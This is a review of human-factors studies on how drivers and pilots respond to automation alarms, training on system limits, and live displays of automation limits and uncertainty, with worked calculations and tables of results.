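Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on without checking when none does. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) reports an experiment in which 32 students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, but false alarms affected both and did more harm to overall performance. On this evidence, a pilot who hears many false alarms may also stop trusting the monitor when it gives no alarm, and divert attention to checking conditions that it already covers.

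Experienced operators do not always respond this way. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts warning air traffic controllers of a possible conflict between two aircraft. About 45 percent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts without a response, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or reacted more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came.

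Those controllers could check each alert against a radar picture. A pilot can likewise check a wind alarm by reading the wind display or asking the tower. But if the alarm means that the camera image is unlike the training data, the pilot may see a clear runway and have no way to tell whether the alarm matters. The students' results may therefore be the better guide to out-of-distribution alarms, although neither study involved a learned controller.

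### The monitor's own envelope

A monitor can also end up outside the conditions it was designed for. DLR's altitude monitor calculates a drone's height above the ground by subtracting the terrain height on a stored map from the drone's satellite altitude. It cannot give a correct height if the map is wrong or the drone flies beyond the mapped area. The runway geometry check needs the runway's true dimensions, so an outdated database could cause false alarms on every approach to a runway whose threshold had moved.

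Statistical detectors have a less visible limit. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), on robots that learn tasks from images and instructions, sets its alarm threshold using a sample of successful runs. The method guarantees that the false-alarm rate on new successful runs stays below a chosen value, but only if those runs are statistically similar to the sample. For the landing controller, a threshold set on summer approaches might produce constant alarms in winter, even if the controller handled both well. Retraining the controller could have a similar effect because it changes the states the controller visits.

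Some conditions have no sensor. Torens and colleagues point out that an engineer can easily write "cobblestones" into an ODD, but a sensor may be unable to distinguish them from concrete. Cloudiness and urban surroundings are hard to detect for the same reason. Engineers can sometimes define such a condition through things that sensors do measure, such as light rain through droplet size and rate of rainfall, or get it from an outside weather service. When they can do neither, or when the necessary sensor fails, the system cannot tell whether it is inside the ODD, and Torens and colleagues conclude that the learned component cannot then be used safely. A display should therefore distinguish "within limits" from "unable to check", because a monitor that gives no warning in either case would mislead the pilot.

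A system can sometimes check its position instead of a condition it can't measure. In the flight test, no sensor measured whether the ground below the drone looked like the ground in the training images, so the team confined flights to a small area of the airfield with a uniform background. The landing controller's manufacturer could similarly approve only certain airports, but snow can cover the fields around any of them. If the monitor has no reliable snow report, the pilot has to check the fields for snow before engaging the controller, and will do so only if someone has explained that snow matters.

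## Do operators who are taught the limits in advance anticipate failures better?

Teaching people a system's limits before they use it usually improves their answers to questions about it. There is less evidence that it makes them act before a failure. The experiments below studied drivers, mostly using SAE Level 1 and 2 assistance systems. Several concern adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Whether engineers wrote the control rules or fitted them to data matters little for these experiments, although the limits of a learned system are harder to list.

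Most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction on partial driving automation and learn mainly by trial and error, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2026). Khastgir and colleagues (2018) proposed the term "informed safety" for telling drivers the system's safety limits so that they can adjust their trust to match. But a briefing could achieve that without making drivers take over earlier, so studies that recorded behaviour are more useful here than those that measured only self-reported trust.

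### Correct, incomplete and incorrect descriptions

Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people one of three descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control (ACC) system. One group of 17 read a correct description, a second group read one that omitted the system's problems, and a third read one that added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes the experiment.

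During each drive, participants also worked on a visual task that took their eyes off the road. Beggiato recorded how often they completed it, assuming that drivers who expected trouble would do less of it. Correctly informed drivers cut back on the task before the difficult situations developed. Drivers who had read the incomplete description did so only on later drives, after they had experienced the problems themselves.

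This is good evidence that a description can produce anticipation, because the measure doesn't prompt drivers to think about failure. The first drive is the most informative, since by the second a driver might be remembering the place rather than the limit. But the task measures attention, and a driver who looks up in time may still take over late.

As the groups gained experience, their beliefs about the system moved towards the correct description. Both groups drove with the same system, but trust rose steadily in the correctly informed group and fell steadily in the group given the incomplete description. A manufacturer that leaves problems out of its manual to protect confidence in the product may therefore lose that confidence later.

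The third group trusted the system less at first, but their trust grew with each drive. The invented problems faded from their memory, and by the second drive they were already less alert to them. That did no harm because the problems weren't real, but a real limit that seldom comes up could fade in the same way. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed 15 drivers who had never used ACC. The drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route on public roads ten times in two months. Learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours at the wheel. Limits that the drivers had read about but not encountered tended to disappear from their understanding of the system.

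A pilot would meet the landing controller's limits even less often. In the previous section's example, 100 of 10,000 approaches were outside the envelope, so a pilot who flies 200 approaches a year would meet about two of them. If these were spread evenly over the six limits, the pilot would meet each limit about once in three years. Beggiato recommends periodic reminders, which a car could show on its display. For pilots, a recurrent simulator session would probably work better than a written reminder, because the instructor can raise the crosswind until the controller reaches its limit.

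### The same facts with a different emphasis

Two of the three descriptions in Beggiato's experiment were wrong or incomplete. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested whether emphasis alone makes a difference. Their 90 participants had never driven a car with a Level 2 system. All drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, which steers and controls speed on mapped motorways and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

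Half the participants learned about a system called "DriveAssist" from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed its capabilities. Both versions contained the same safety information. Within each half, participants read a printed guide, watched a video or watched a researcher demonstrate the system on the road.

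After the training, 88 of the 90 participants knew they had to keep watching the road and be ready to take control. But for 7 of 18 driving situations, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the system would cope. The group was also significantly more confident that the system would avoid a crash in each of the eight possible collisions on the questionnaire, though the system would be unlikely to avoid most of them by itself. Participants then drove about 31 miles on a motorway.

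| Measure | DriveAssist: limits stressed | AutonoDrive: capabilities stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Knew before the drive that lane lines must be visible | 96% | 76% |
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to cars alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Needed more than 5 seconds to take the wheel at an unexpected handover | 6% | 23% |

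The third and fourth rows indicate confidence rather than misuse, because the system allows hands-free driving. The last row covers the moment when the car reached the end of the system's mapped area and handed back control with a flashing light and a beep, but no advance notice. Of the drivers whose times Singer and Jenness report, 58 took the wheel in under four seconds and 15 took longer. At the road's 60 mph limit, a car travels about 107 m in four seconds. The difference between the DriveAssist and AutonoDrive groups on this measure was not statistically significant. A researcher in the passenger seat told slow drivers to take over, which shortened the longest times.

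The drivers who had watched a demonstration were the least likely to respond within four seconds, yet they found the training more useful than the others did. Singer and Jenness suggest that seeing the system work had made these drivers more confident. If so, manufacturers that teach limits through a smooth demonstration risk making drivers overconfident.

The drive made some beliefs less accurate. Before it, 27 percent of the DriveAssist group wrongly believed that the system would slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high, and afterwards 62 percent did. Experience had corrected mistaken beliefs in Beggiato's simulator, where drivers encountered the problems. But Singer and Jenness's participants had an easy motorway drive that seldom tested their beliefs.

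Introductory material had a larger effect on takeovers in a 2018 German simulator experiment with a Level 3 system, described by Singer and Jenness. The material was written to raise or lower trust. Drivers given the version that raised trust looked away from the road for longer, responded more slowly to an urgent handover and were more likely to crash. Emphasis may have made less difference on the American motorway partly because the handover there involved no immediate danger.

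### Better knowledge without better decisions

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance*, tested whether fuller training leads to better decisions. In their first experiment, 60 people learned about adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping assistance and Hyundai's Highway Driving Assist, a Level 2 system. One group of 20 watched a basic video explaining what each feature does and where it becomes unreliable. The second group's video added warnings about overtrust and distraction, and the third group also received feedback on their answers to a knowledge test.

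Knowledge improved in every group. Scores on ACC rose from 70 to 82 percent with the basic video and from 62 to 91 percent with feedback. Part of the gain from feedback may come from remembering the answers, because the experimenters gave this group the correct answers before asking the same questions again.

Participants then drove in a simulator and were told to switch a feature off when they thought it had reached its limits. Their decisions were correct 68 to 72 percent of the time, whichever training they had received. Accuracy varied far more by situation than by training. The table gives the results for seven of the eight situations.

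| Situation | Feature in use | Correct action | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic ahead | ACC | Switch off | 98% |
| Speed limit falls from 55 to 40 mph | ACC | Slow down | 92% |
| Ordinary road, no limit reached | Lane-keeping assistance | Leave on | 78% |
| Sharp curve on a rural road | ACC | Switch off and slow down | 73% |
| Moderate motorway curve, no limit reached | Highway Driving Assist | Leave on | 58% |
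| Faded lane lines | Lane-keeping assistance | Switch off | 48% |
| Dark tunnel | ACC | Switch off | 43% |

Drivers were best at switching off adaptive cruise control (ACC) when they would have braked anyway, such as for a queue of traffic, because braking switches ACC off. In a tunnel, their only reason to intervene was knowing that the system may work poorly in dim light. All the participants had learned about this limit minutes earlier, but more than half still left ACC on.

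Even the 48 percent for faded lines probably overstates how well drivers recognised that limit. On the ordinary road, 22 percent of drivers made the wrong decision, presumably in most cases by switching lane-keeping off unnecessarily. If a similar share would have switched it off whatever the lines looked like, the faded lines changed the decision of only about a quarter of the drivers.

Zhang and colleagues programmed every feature to keep working in these situations, so they scored drivers against the declared limits, not how the features actually performed. A driver who left ACC on in the tunnel may have seen it working well and reasonably decided to keep using it.

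The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. In each group, 20 people made eight decisions each, or 160 in total. Even if those decisions were independent, two groups would have to differ by about 10 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant on a standard test. Because every group received the basic training, the experiment can't show whether that training was better than none.

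A second experiment, with another 60 people, compared video training with training in a real car, and also compared watching with practising. Training in the car improved knowledge more than the videos did. In its summary of both experiments, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) reports no evidence that any type of training significantly improved decisions about switching the systems off.

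In *Should I take over* (2019), Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues tested whether knowledge of a partially automated car helps drivers decide when to take control. They gave drivers written information like that in owner's manuals, then measured both their knowledge and their takeover decisions. Zhang and colleagues, in their review of earlier training studies, report that this information did not help drivers make those decisions.

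Some evidence points the other way. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied 26 people, some of whom already used ACC. The users' understanding of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. This supports teaching people how a system works rather than trying to adjust their trust directly. But the users had formed their understanding before the experiment, and those who understood ACC well may simply have been more careful drivers.

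Beggiato's positive result and Zhang and colleagues' null result are compatible. Beggiato compared drivers who knew about a limit with drivers who did not, whereas all of Zhang and colleagues' participants had learned the limits and differed only in what else they received. A reasonable reading is that a first, accurate description helps and that further teaching in the same style adds little. However, the result from Boelhouwer and colleagues is evidence against a first description helping, at least when it is written like a manual.

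### Recalling the limit, recognising the condition and acting in time

A driver who knows that ACC may fail in dim light still has to remember this on the way to a tunnel, recognise that the tunnel is dark enough to matter, and switch the system off before the car enters. The probability of getting all of this right is

P(recall) × P(recognise, given recall) × P(act in time, given both).

With invented values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, the driver succeeds about 45 percent of the time. If better training raises recall to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the success rate rises to about 50 percent. A clear improvement on a knowledge test can therefore produce a change in behaviour too small for an experiment with 20 people per group to detect.

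Remembering a system's limits is harder on the road than in a test. A test question such as "Does the system work well in fog?" already mentions the fog, but a driver has to recall the limit unprompted, perhaps months after reading about it. Zhang and colleagues' participants had just finished their training and were told to look for limits, so ordinary owners would probably do worse.

Operators who know a limit still need a visible sign to recognize when they have reached it. Even if Singer and Jenness's participants knew that the system worked only on mapped roads, nothing on the motorway marked where the map ended. The landing controller's gap at 14 knots and 3,200 m has no visible sign either.

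Drivers also need time to act. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, drivers who made the correct decision took 10.5 seconds on average to switch the feature off. At 55 mph a car covers about 257 m in that time. The average is this long partly because, for tunnels, timing began when the driver could see the entrance. Even so, most of these drivers switched the feature off after the limit had begun to apply.

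Training can address each of these steps separately. A short list is easier to recall than a long one. A photograph of lane markings that are just too faint would help operators recognize the limit better than the words "poor markings". To act, operators need a procedure, such as "if the tower reports gusts above 15 knots, fly manually". A display that shows the limit at the right moment would reduce the need for recall. The next section considers whether such displays work.

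### Teaching the limits or teaching responsibility

DeGuzman (2023) argues in her doctoral thesis that training drivers on the limitations of driver assistance may be impractical because there are so many to learn and remember. She proposes instead teaching drivers what they are responsible for while the system is on. In her survey, among drivers with experience of driver assistance, knowledge of the limitations did not significantly affect trust or the intention to rely on the system.

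Another argument for this approach is that no list of limits is complete. A driver who has memorised twelve limits may relax when none of them applies, even though a limit that was not on the list does. The instruction to watch the road and be ready to steer also covers conditions that the manufacturer did not anticipate, including those that Kaakai and colleagues call novelty.

In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) used live remote sessions to compare training on the limits of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) with training on the driver's responsibility. They found no difference in people's knowledge of the systems or in how much people intended to rely on them. Both kinds of training lowered trust in situations where the systems might not work. If responsibility training does as well in less time, it is the better choice for most drivers.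 But people may not act as they intend, and the lack of a difference could also mean that neither kind of training changed much.

In a later simulator experiment, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman and colleagues compared the behaviour of drivers given limitation-focused training, responsibility-focused training or no training, in a car that monitored their attention. They report benefits from responsibility-focused training but none from limitation-focused training. When nothing on the road hinted at an upcoming event, the responsibility group made fewer glances of three seconds or more at a secondary task than either other group.

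DeGuzman and colleagues report that drivers who had learned the limitations took over more slowly than drivers with responsibility training or no training. Responsibility training did not make drivers faster than no training. Drivers who had learned a list of limitations may have spent time deciding whether the situation was on it, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

In *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety*, Shi presents a proposal by the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) that also puts the person's role first, reducing the SAE levels to three roles.

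| Role | SAE levels | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1 and 2 | Watch the road, supervise the system and correct it at once when necessary |
| Fallback-ready user | 3 | Other activities are allowed, but respond to a request to intervene: first look at the traffic, then switch the system off |
| Passenger | 4 and 5 | No part in the driving |

The role can change during a journey. Someone who takes over from a Level 3 system becomes the driver again, with all of a driver's duties. Euro NCAP, which rates cars for consumers, already uses the concept.

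Shi supports the proposal with research on social norms. People tend to do what they think others do, so a campaign announcing that many drivers misuse these systems may make misuse seem normal. She therefore recommends explaining correct use. This is a good reason to avoid headlines about misuse but a weaker objection to teaching limits, because a statement such as "The camera cannot follow faded lines" implies nothing about what other drivers do. The proposal is a communication concept, and Shi presents no experiment on whether it changes behaviour.

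The best argument for teaching limits is that people can know their role and still misjudge the system. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, nearly everyone understood the driver's role, so more teaching about it could hardly have improved their answers. Yet many of them believed that the car would respond to vehicles alongside. A driver who believes this may watch the road carefully and still wait too long for the car to react.

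Knowing the limits also helps people decide when to pay the most attention. Nobody can concentrate fully for three hours, and Beggiato's correctly informed drivers put the side task down when trouble was likely. Even the 2024 experiment offers some support, because the more successful course, responsibility training, also taught drivers about particular situations and worked better for events it had covered. For those events, drivers spent more of their time looking at the preceding cues.

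Teaching operators only that they are responsible does little to help them decide whether to switch a system on. A pilot with an 18-knot crosswind has to know that the landing controller's limit is 15 knots. Being ready to take over does not replace that knowledge, because the pilot should not engage the controller at all. The case for teaching responsibility alone is therefore much weaker in aviation, where operators check conditions against limits before an approach, than for a car system that a driver switches on with little thought.

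It is probably best to teach most operators the role first and then a few selected limits. The most important limits to include are those that operators would not anticipate from ordinary skill, such as the tunnel in Zhang and colleagues' experiment or snow-covered fields for the landing controller. Training could leave out heavy traffic, since 98 percent of drivers dealt with it correctly. No experiment described here has tested this selective approach.

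### What owners know, and where they use their systems

People who own a system may not know its limits. A 2021 paper by DeGuzman and Donmez concludes, according to its title, that drivers have limited knowledge of ACC even when they own it. The paper is on the reading list in the National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025). Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues note that users are partly or wholly unaware of some of ACC's limitations. Many drivers in the Dutch road test of Autosteer also misjudged its limits, although all had used lane-keeping systems before.

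Drivers learn some limits from experience much better than others. Zhang and colleagues cite 2022 tests by the American Automobile Association in which five Level 2 systems had a problem about once every eight miles. The problems included leaving the lane and failing to slow down, and 73 percent involved lane-keeping. An owner of such a car would soon learn not to depend on the steering, but might drive for months before discovering a limit of the braking.

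These surveys measure what owners believe, so they don't show how often owners use a system outside its limits. Recorded driving can show this, but the figure depends on how the rate is defined. Suppose an owner has the system on for 100 hours in a year, including 5 hours in rain heavier than the limit. Use outside the limit is then 5 percent of total use. But if the owner drove in such rain for only 6 hours that year, the system was on for 83 percent of the time when it should have been off. The first figure indicates exposure to risk, and the second is a better guide to whether the owner observes the limit.

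Recordings alone can't show whether an owner didn't know about the rain limit, forgot it or chose to ignore it. Training might help with the first two but would do little about the third. Adding interviews could distinguish the three. In the work reported in *Design for Perception* (2023), Novakazi and her colleagues recorded driving around Gothenburg for seven months and then interviewed drivers about how they understood and used their systems. To apply this method to limits, researchers would also need weather and road data for each journey, to tell when the car was outside its declared conditions.

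### How far the results apply to pilots

None of these experiments tested pilots or air traffic controllers. Pilots should find it easier than drivers to remember the limits, because they train on a particular type of aircraft, repeat that training, and can brief each other on the limits before an approach, when they still have time to look them up. But they may find it harder to recognize when they have reached a limit, because gaps in a learned controller's training coverage can't be seen from the cockpit and can change when the manufacturer retrains the controller.

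The driver studies suggest how to run an experiment with pilots. One group would receive no briefing on the landing controller's limits, another would learn only that they must supervise the controller, and a third would learn each limit, how to recognize it, and what to do about it. Researchers would then compare how often pilots took over before a failure and how often they took over when the controller would not have failed. Testing some pilots again six months later would show how much they had forgotten.

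Examiners could use the same measures. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, develops guidelines for testing users of Level 3 systems, based on work with eight professional driving assessors. The assessors thought aloud in real traffic jams while supervising a simulated system and responding to requests to take over. Aviation already has examiners and recurrent checks, so an authority could add to those checks a landing approach in which the wind slowly rises past the controller's limit, and record when the pilot takes control.

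## Do live displays of the limits help operators near them?

With training alone, operators must recall a limit at the moment it matters, whereas a display can show it while the system is running. The display could help operators respond faster once the system has reached a limit, or see the limit coming and act before the system gets there. Papers on takeovers often report both effects as better performance, but either can occur without the other.

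In an NHTSA-published study of early adopters of adaptive cruise control (ACC), only one driver failed to respond to the system's alerts when critical events exceeded its limits. But only two participants understood that the ACC in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles, so few could have predicted that failure without an alert.

The experiments below all put drivers in simulators, where the experimenters decided when the automation would fail. None tested a learned controller.

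### Turning radar readings into a picture of the braking limit

*Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) describes a display for an ACC system that could brake at no more than 0.28 g, or about 2.75 m/s². A small dashboard screen showed a yellow shape that changed continuously with three quantities. In the table, d is the distance to the car ahead, v is the driver's own speed and u is the speed of the car ahead.

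| Quantity | Formula | Change in the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | d ÷ v | Sinks towards the bottom of the screen as the headway gets shorter |
| Inverse time to collision | (v − u) ÷ d | Grows taller, and fills the screen's height at the point of collision |
| Closing speed | v − u | Grows wider as the car approaches faster |

While the car is closing in or matching speed, the shape is a triangle like a "give way" sign. When the car ahead pulls away, it becomes a trapezoid. One fixed dashed line on the screen marks the 1.5-second headway the ACC normally keeps, and two sloping ones mark the 0.28 g limit. If the shape grows past the sloping lines, the ACC is already braking as hard as it can.

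A short calculation explains why width and height are useful things to show. If the car ahead holds a steady speed, the braking needed to avoid hitting it is

(v − u)² ÷ 2d = ½ × (v − u) × (v − u) ÷ d,

which is half the product of the quantities that set the shape's width and height. A car closing at 10 m/s from 37.5 m away needs to brake at 1.3 m/s², well within the limit. At the same closing speed from 15 m away it needs 3.3 m/s², which is too much for the ACC. The boundary is at about 18 m. The fixed lines on the display simplify this relationship, and a car ahead that is still braking would require more.

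Seppelt and Lee told drivers that the ACC had a maximum braking power and that the shape showed speed and distance, but did not explain the three quantities or what the lines meant.

### What drivers did with the braking display

The experiment had 24 drivers aged 25 to 40, some with the display and some without. Each made four 20-minute drives, two by hand and two with ACC available. In heavy traffic, the car ahead repeatedly braked at 0.75 to 0.91 g, roughly three times what the ACC could manage. In rain, the radar lost the car ahead for half a second to about five seconds, and the ACC sped up as if the road were clear. Each ACC drive contained 44 planned failures, but a driver experienced one only if the ACC was on at the time.

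In traffic, drivers without the display took longer to brake as the failures became more severe. Drivers with it braked after a similar delay each time, at a headway of about 1.5 seconds, and had no collisions, compared with five in the other group. Seppelt and Lee report this difference as statistically significant, but it rests on only five collisions. If each had been equally likely to happen in either group, all five would have occurred in the same group about 6 percent of the time. A single driver could also have had more than one of the collisions.

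The display made the shrinking gap easier to see. Drivers often miss such changes at first because they begin gradually. The display could not predict that the car ahead would brake, so the traffic result is mainly evidence that drivers responded faster.

The same experiment provides a little evidence that the display helped some drivers anticipate trouble. Seppelt and Lee sorted 163 occasions on which drivers switched off the ACC into eight groups, using measures such as headway and how hard the driver braked. Their counts give 38 safe interventions by drivers with the display and 27 by drivers without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Each set of drivers made 49 unsafe, late interventions. However, drivers with the display made nine of the eleven interventions in a group of early ones, which happened mostly in traffic and before the hardest braking began. The statistical test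 treated repeated interventions by the same driver as independent, which weakens this evidence.

Seppelt and Lee found no significant benefit from the display when the ACC failed in rain. The display's shape faded from yellow to grey as the rain grew heavier, and it froze whenever the radar lost the car ahead. The fading made the freezing harder to notice. More fundamentally, the display used the same radar information as the ACC, so it had no current information about the gap just when the driver needed it.

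Drivers coped fairly well anyway, because they could see the rain. They often switched the ACC off while the car ahead was still far away, 19 times with the display and 18 times without it. A display adds little when the operator already has a good cue. It could add more in the landing example, because a pilot can't feel a 14-knot crosswind as easily as a driver can see heavy rain. That would require a wind reading that doesn't come from the controller's own camera.

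In an experiment by Seppelt and Lee, a continuous display seems to have made driving easier, at least when the driver's other task was not visual. This is some evidence against the objection that such displays distract. Drivers answered spoken questions about restaurants while driving. In the rain drives, those with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were no less accurate.

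### Continuous information compared with warnings

The first experiment compared the display with no display, so a simple warning might have worked as well. Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. Some received warnings at particular moments, and others received continuous information about how close the ACC was to its limits. Drivers with continuous information relied on the ACC more appropriately, responded proactively to failures more often and understood the system better.

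This is stronger evidence of anticipation than the first experiment provided, because earlier action came with better understanding. A continuous display lets the driver watch many ordinary approaches to the limit and learn what usually precedes them, whereas a warning at the limit gives only one piece of information. Seppelt's doctoral thesis, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (2009), makes the related point that a useful display shows how the current situation affects the automation's capability, which an icon showing only that the ACC is on cannot do.

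A second experiment in the 2019 paper compared a visual display, a sound display and a combination of the two, and the combination did best. According to the paper, however, complex features can make continuous feedback demanding to follow. The results therefore support giving drivers continuous information that they can take in easily, but they don't show that more information is always better.

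The braking limit is unusually convenient to display. Unlike many other limits, it is a single number, and the radar measures what is needed to compare the situation with it.

### Displays of the automation's uncertainty

Where engineers cannot draw an exact boundary, they can show how uncertain the automation is. Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested this with 59 drivers of a simulated automated car in snow. One group saw seven bars in the instrument cluster that indicated how well the car could cope. On average, these drivers took over faster when they needed to than a control group without the bars. They also spent more time looking away from the road and trusted the system less.

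Beller and colleagues (2013) used a simpler signal, a face with a confused expression and open palms. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, they compared drivers with and without this symbol, at high and low levels of automation reliability. All the drivers had other tasks to do. When the automation failed, those with the symbol had more time left before a collision. They also had better situation awareness and understood better that the automation could fail. Unlike Helldin's drivers, they trusted the automation more than the control group did.

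Takeovers improved in both of these experiments, but trust rose in one and fell in the other. Perhaps the bars displayed in snow kept reminding drivers that the system was performing poorly, whereas a symbol that appears only at times can reassure them when it is absent. Whatever the reason, a designer who aimed only to raise or lower trust would have learned little from either result about how safely drivers would take over.

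The effects on attention are easier to reconcile. Performance on the side task suggests that Beller's drivers paid more attention to driving in critical situations, while Helldin's drivers looked away more overall. A driver who expects a display to warn of trouble can reasonably look away at other times. But the driver then depends on the display, and an unreliable one could be worse than none.

Suppose that a driver without a display notices 70 percent of failures in time. With a display, the driver notices 95 percent of the failures that it flags but only 40 percent of those that it misses, because of looking away more. If p is the share of failures that the display flags, the driver notices

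0.95p + 0.40(1 − p)

of them. A display that flags 90 percent of failures raises the total to about 90 percent. One that flags half lowers it to about 68 percent, slightly worse than having no display. The break-even point with these invented numbers is about 55 percent.

Learned controllers could easily fall short of that. The internal-value monitor on Dario and colleagues' runway detector caught only about 20 percent of errors. With a display that had that detection rate, the driver in the example would notice only 51 percent of failures. In a simulator, experimenters can make the uncertainty signal as accurate as they like, so Helldin's and Beller's results are evidence that drivers can use uncertainty information, but they do not establish that a learned controller can supply it.

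Visual displays of uncertainty can also take effort to use. *Automation Transparency*, another simulator study, showed drivers several levels of uncertainty. The drivers adjusted where they looked to match the level and took over more safely, but the display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. Kunze (2019) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving*, that people doing something else are likely to miss changes in a display that they have to look at directly. Seppelt and Lee's drivers had a spoken side task, which may be why their display did not have the same drawbacks. Pilots near the runway are also using their eyes for something else, so the less favourable result from *Automation Transparency* is probably more relevant to them.

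### Messages when the car reaches the edge of its ODD

A system can also wait until a takeover is necessary and then explain why. Ohtani, Egami and colleagues (2021), in *Human Machine Interface with Driver in Highly Automated Driving (Fourth Report)*, tested five visual messages on 30 drivers who were busy with another task while the car drove itself. The car was about to leave its ODD, which would end the automation, and drivers had 15 seconds (about 417 m at 100 km/h) to deal with the takeover request.

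The five messages were a figure without words, "Please Take-Over", "Highway Exit", "Automated Drive OFF", and "Automated Drive OFF" combined with a request to take over. With the figure alone or "Highway Exit", drivers tended to keep doing the other task, and the car moved further sideways. "Highway Exit" gave the reason for the boundary, but drivers had to work out for themselves that they needed to take the wheel.

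A motorway exit on a planned route is among the easiest boundaries to foresee, because the system can find it on a map. But the experiment measured how drivers responded after a message, so it did not test whether they would have expected the boundary without one. The result applies to the wording of a request and is no reason to withhold explanations from drivers at other times.

Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Driver's Comprehension of ADS's System Limitations*, simulated an SAE Level 3 car on a motorway at 80 km/h. The car could not handle curves with a radius below 230 m or fog that reduced visibility to less than 40 m. All 17 drivers first read these limits in a manual, along with others that would not come up. One group then heard "Take over!" ten seconds before the automation reached a limit. The other group also heard the cause, as in "Sharp curve, take over!"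 or "Thick fog, take over!"

Nine of the drives combined fog with a curve, but in each, at most one of the two was beyond the limit. A driver who heard only "Take over!" on a sharp curve in thin fog could conclude that thin fog was the problem. Naming the cause prevents this mistake, and it gave the drivers a chance to learn the limit by comparing one drive with the next.

After the drives, participants judged whether the automation could handle 13 combinations of road and visibility. The median score was 12 for drivers who had heard the cause and 8 for those who had not, which is also the score for answering "no" every time. But the questions repeated conditions the drivers had just experienced, so some may have remembered particular drives instead of learning the general limits.

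To test behaviour, the experimenters ended with a sharp curve for which the system issued no request. Of the nine drivers who had previously heard the causes named, three crashed, compared with four of the other eight. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), so it does not support the paper's conclusion that naming the cause reduces collisions. The evidence that it improves understanding is reasonably good.

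### Explaining the reason after the takeover

A larger experiment gives better evidence that repeated explanations can help drivers anticipate a limit. In *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used almost the same drives with 45 people aged 22 to 28. One group of 15 heard only "Take over!", another also heard the cause, and a third heard the cause and later a fuller reason. For a curve, the fuller reason was that the system has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when the radius is less than 230 m.

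The reason played for ten seconds, starting five seconds after the driver switched the automation back on, so the driver did not have to listen to it while taking control. Over the 13 learning drives, each person received eight requests, so someone in the third group could hear each of the two reasons four times.

The fourteenth drive again had a sharp curve and no request. The automation switched itself off at its limit, and a car whose driver did nothing would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later. Of the 15 drivers who had heard both causes and reasons, 12 took over before the automation switched off, compared with only 4 and 5 drivers in the other two groups. One driver who had heard both crashed, compared with six who had heard only the cause and seven who had heard neither.

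The drivers had no live cue on that last curve, so those who took over early had to rely on what they had learned or could see on the road. The timing of their takeovers therefore tests prediction more directly than reaction time after an alarm does. The comparison also suggests that naming the cause was not enough by itself to make drivers take over earlier. Drivers who had heard only causes scored well on the knowledge test (median 12 out of 13) but did not take over significantly earlier than those who had heard only "Take over!".

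The evidence for adding the fuller reason is weaker than these counts alone would indicate. Drivers took over earlier on average with the reason than with the cause alone, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The result also depended on a limit that drivers could recognise. Road signs in the simulator gave the radius of each curve, and the final curve had the same radius and the same clear weather as one that had triggered a request four drives earlier. Some drivers may have recognised the curve without using the general rule.

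Matsuo and colleagues also did not report how often people took over on gentle curves that the automation could handle. Drivers who had simply become nervous about curves would also take over early on the last one. The third group's perfect median score makes nervousness less likely to be the full explanation, because the test included gentle curves. Drivers were also not required to do a side task, although Level 3 systems are largely meant to free them to do something else.

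In an earlier experiment that Matsuo and colleagues describe, Körber and colleagues (2018) gave drivers an explanation 14 seconds after each takeover request. Drivers felt that they understood the system better, but their trust and acceptance did not change, and the researchers did not check whether the drivers' understanding was correct. Feeling that they understand an explanation does not reliably show whether drivers will take over when the system fails to issue a request.

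### Faster response and better prediction

The table separates the two results for each experiment. "Not tested" means that the reported measures do not isolate that effect.

| Experiment | Response once a limit was reached or a request came | Prediction beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| First ACC display, Seppelt and Lee | Better in traffic, no clear benefit when radar failed in rain | Weak evidence in traffic, none in rain |
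| Continuous information against warnings, Seppelt and Lee | Not separated from earlier action | Better |
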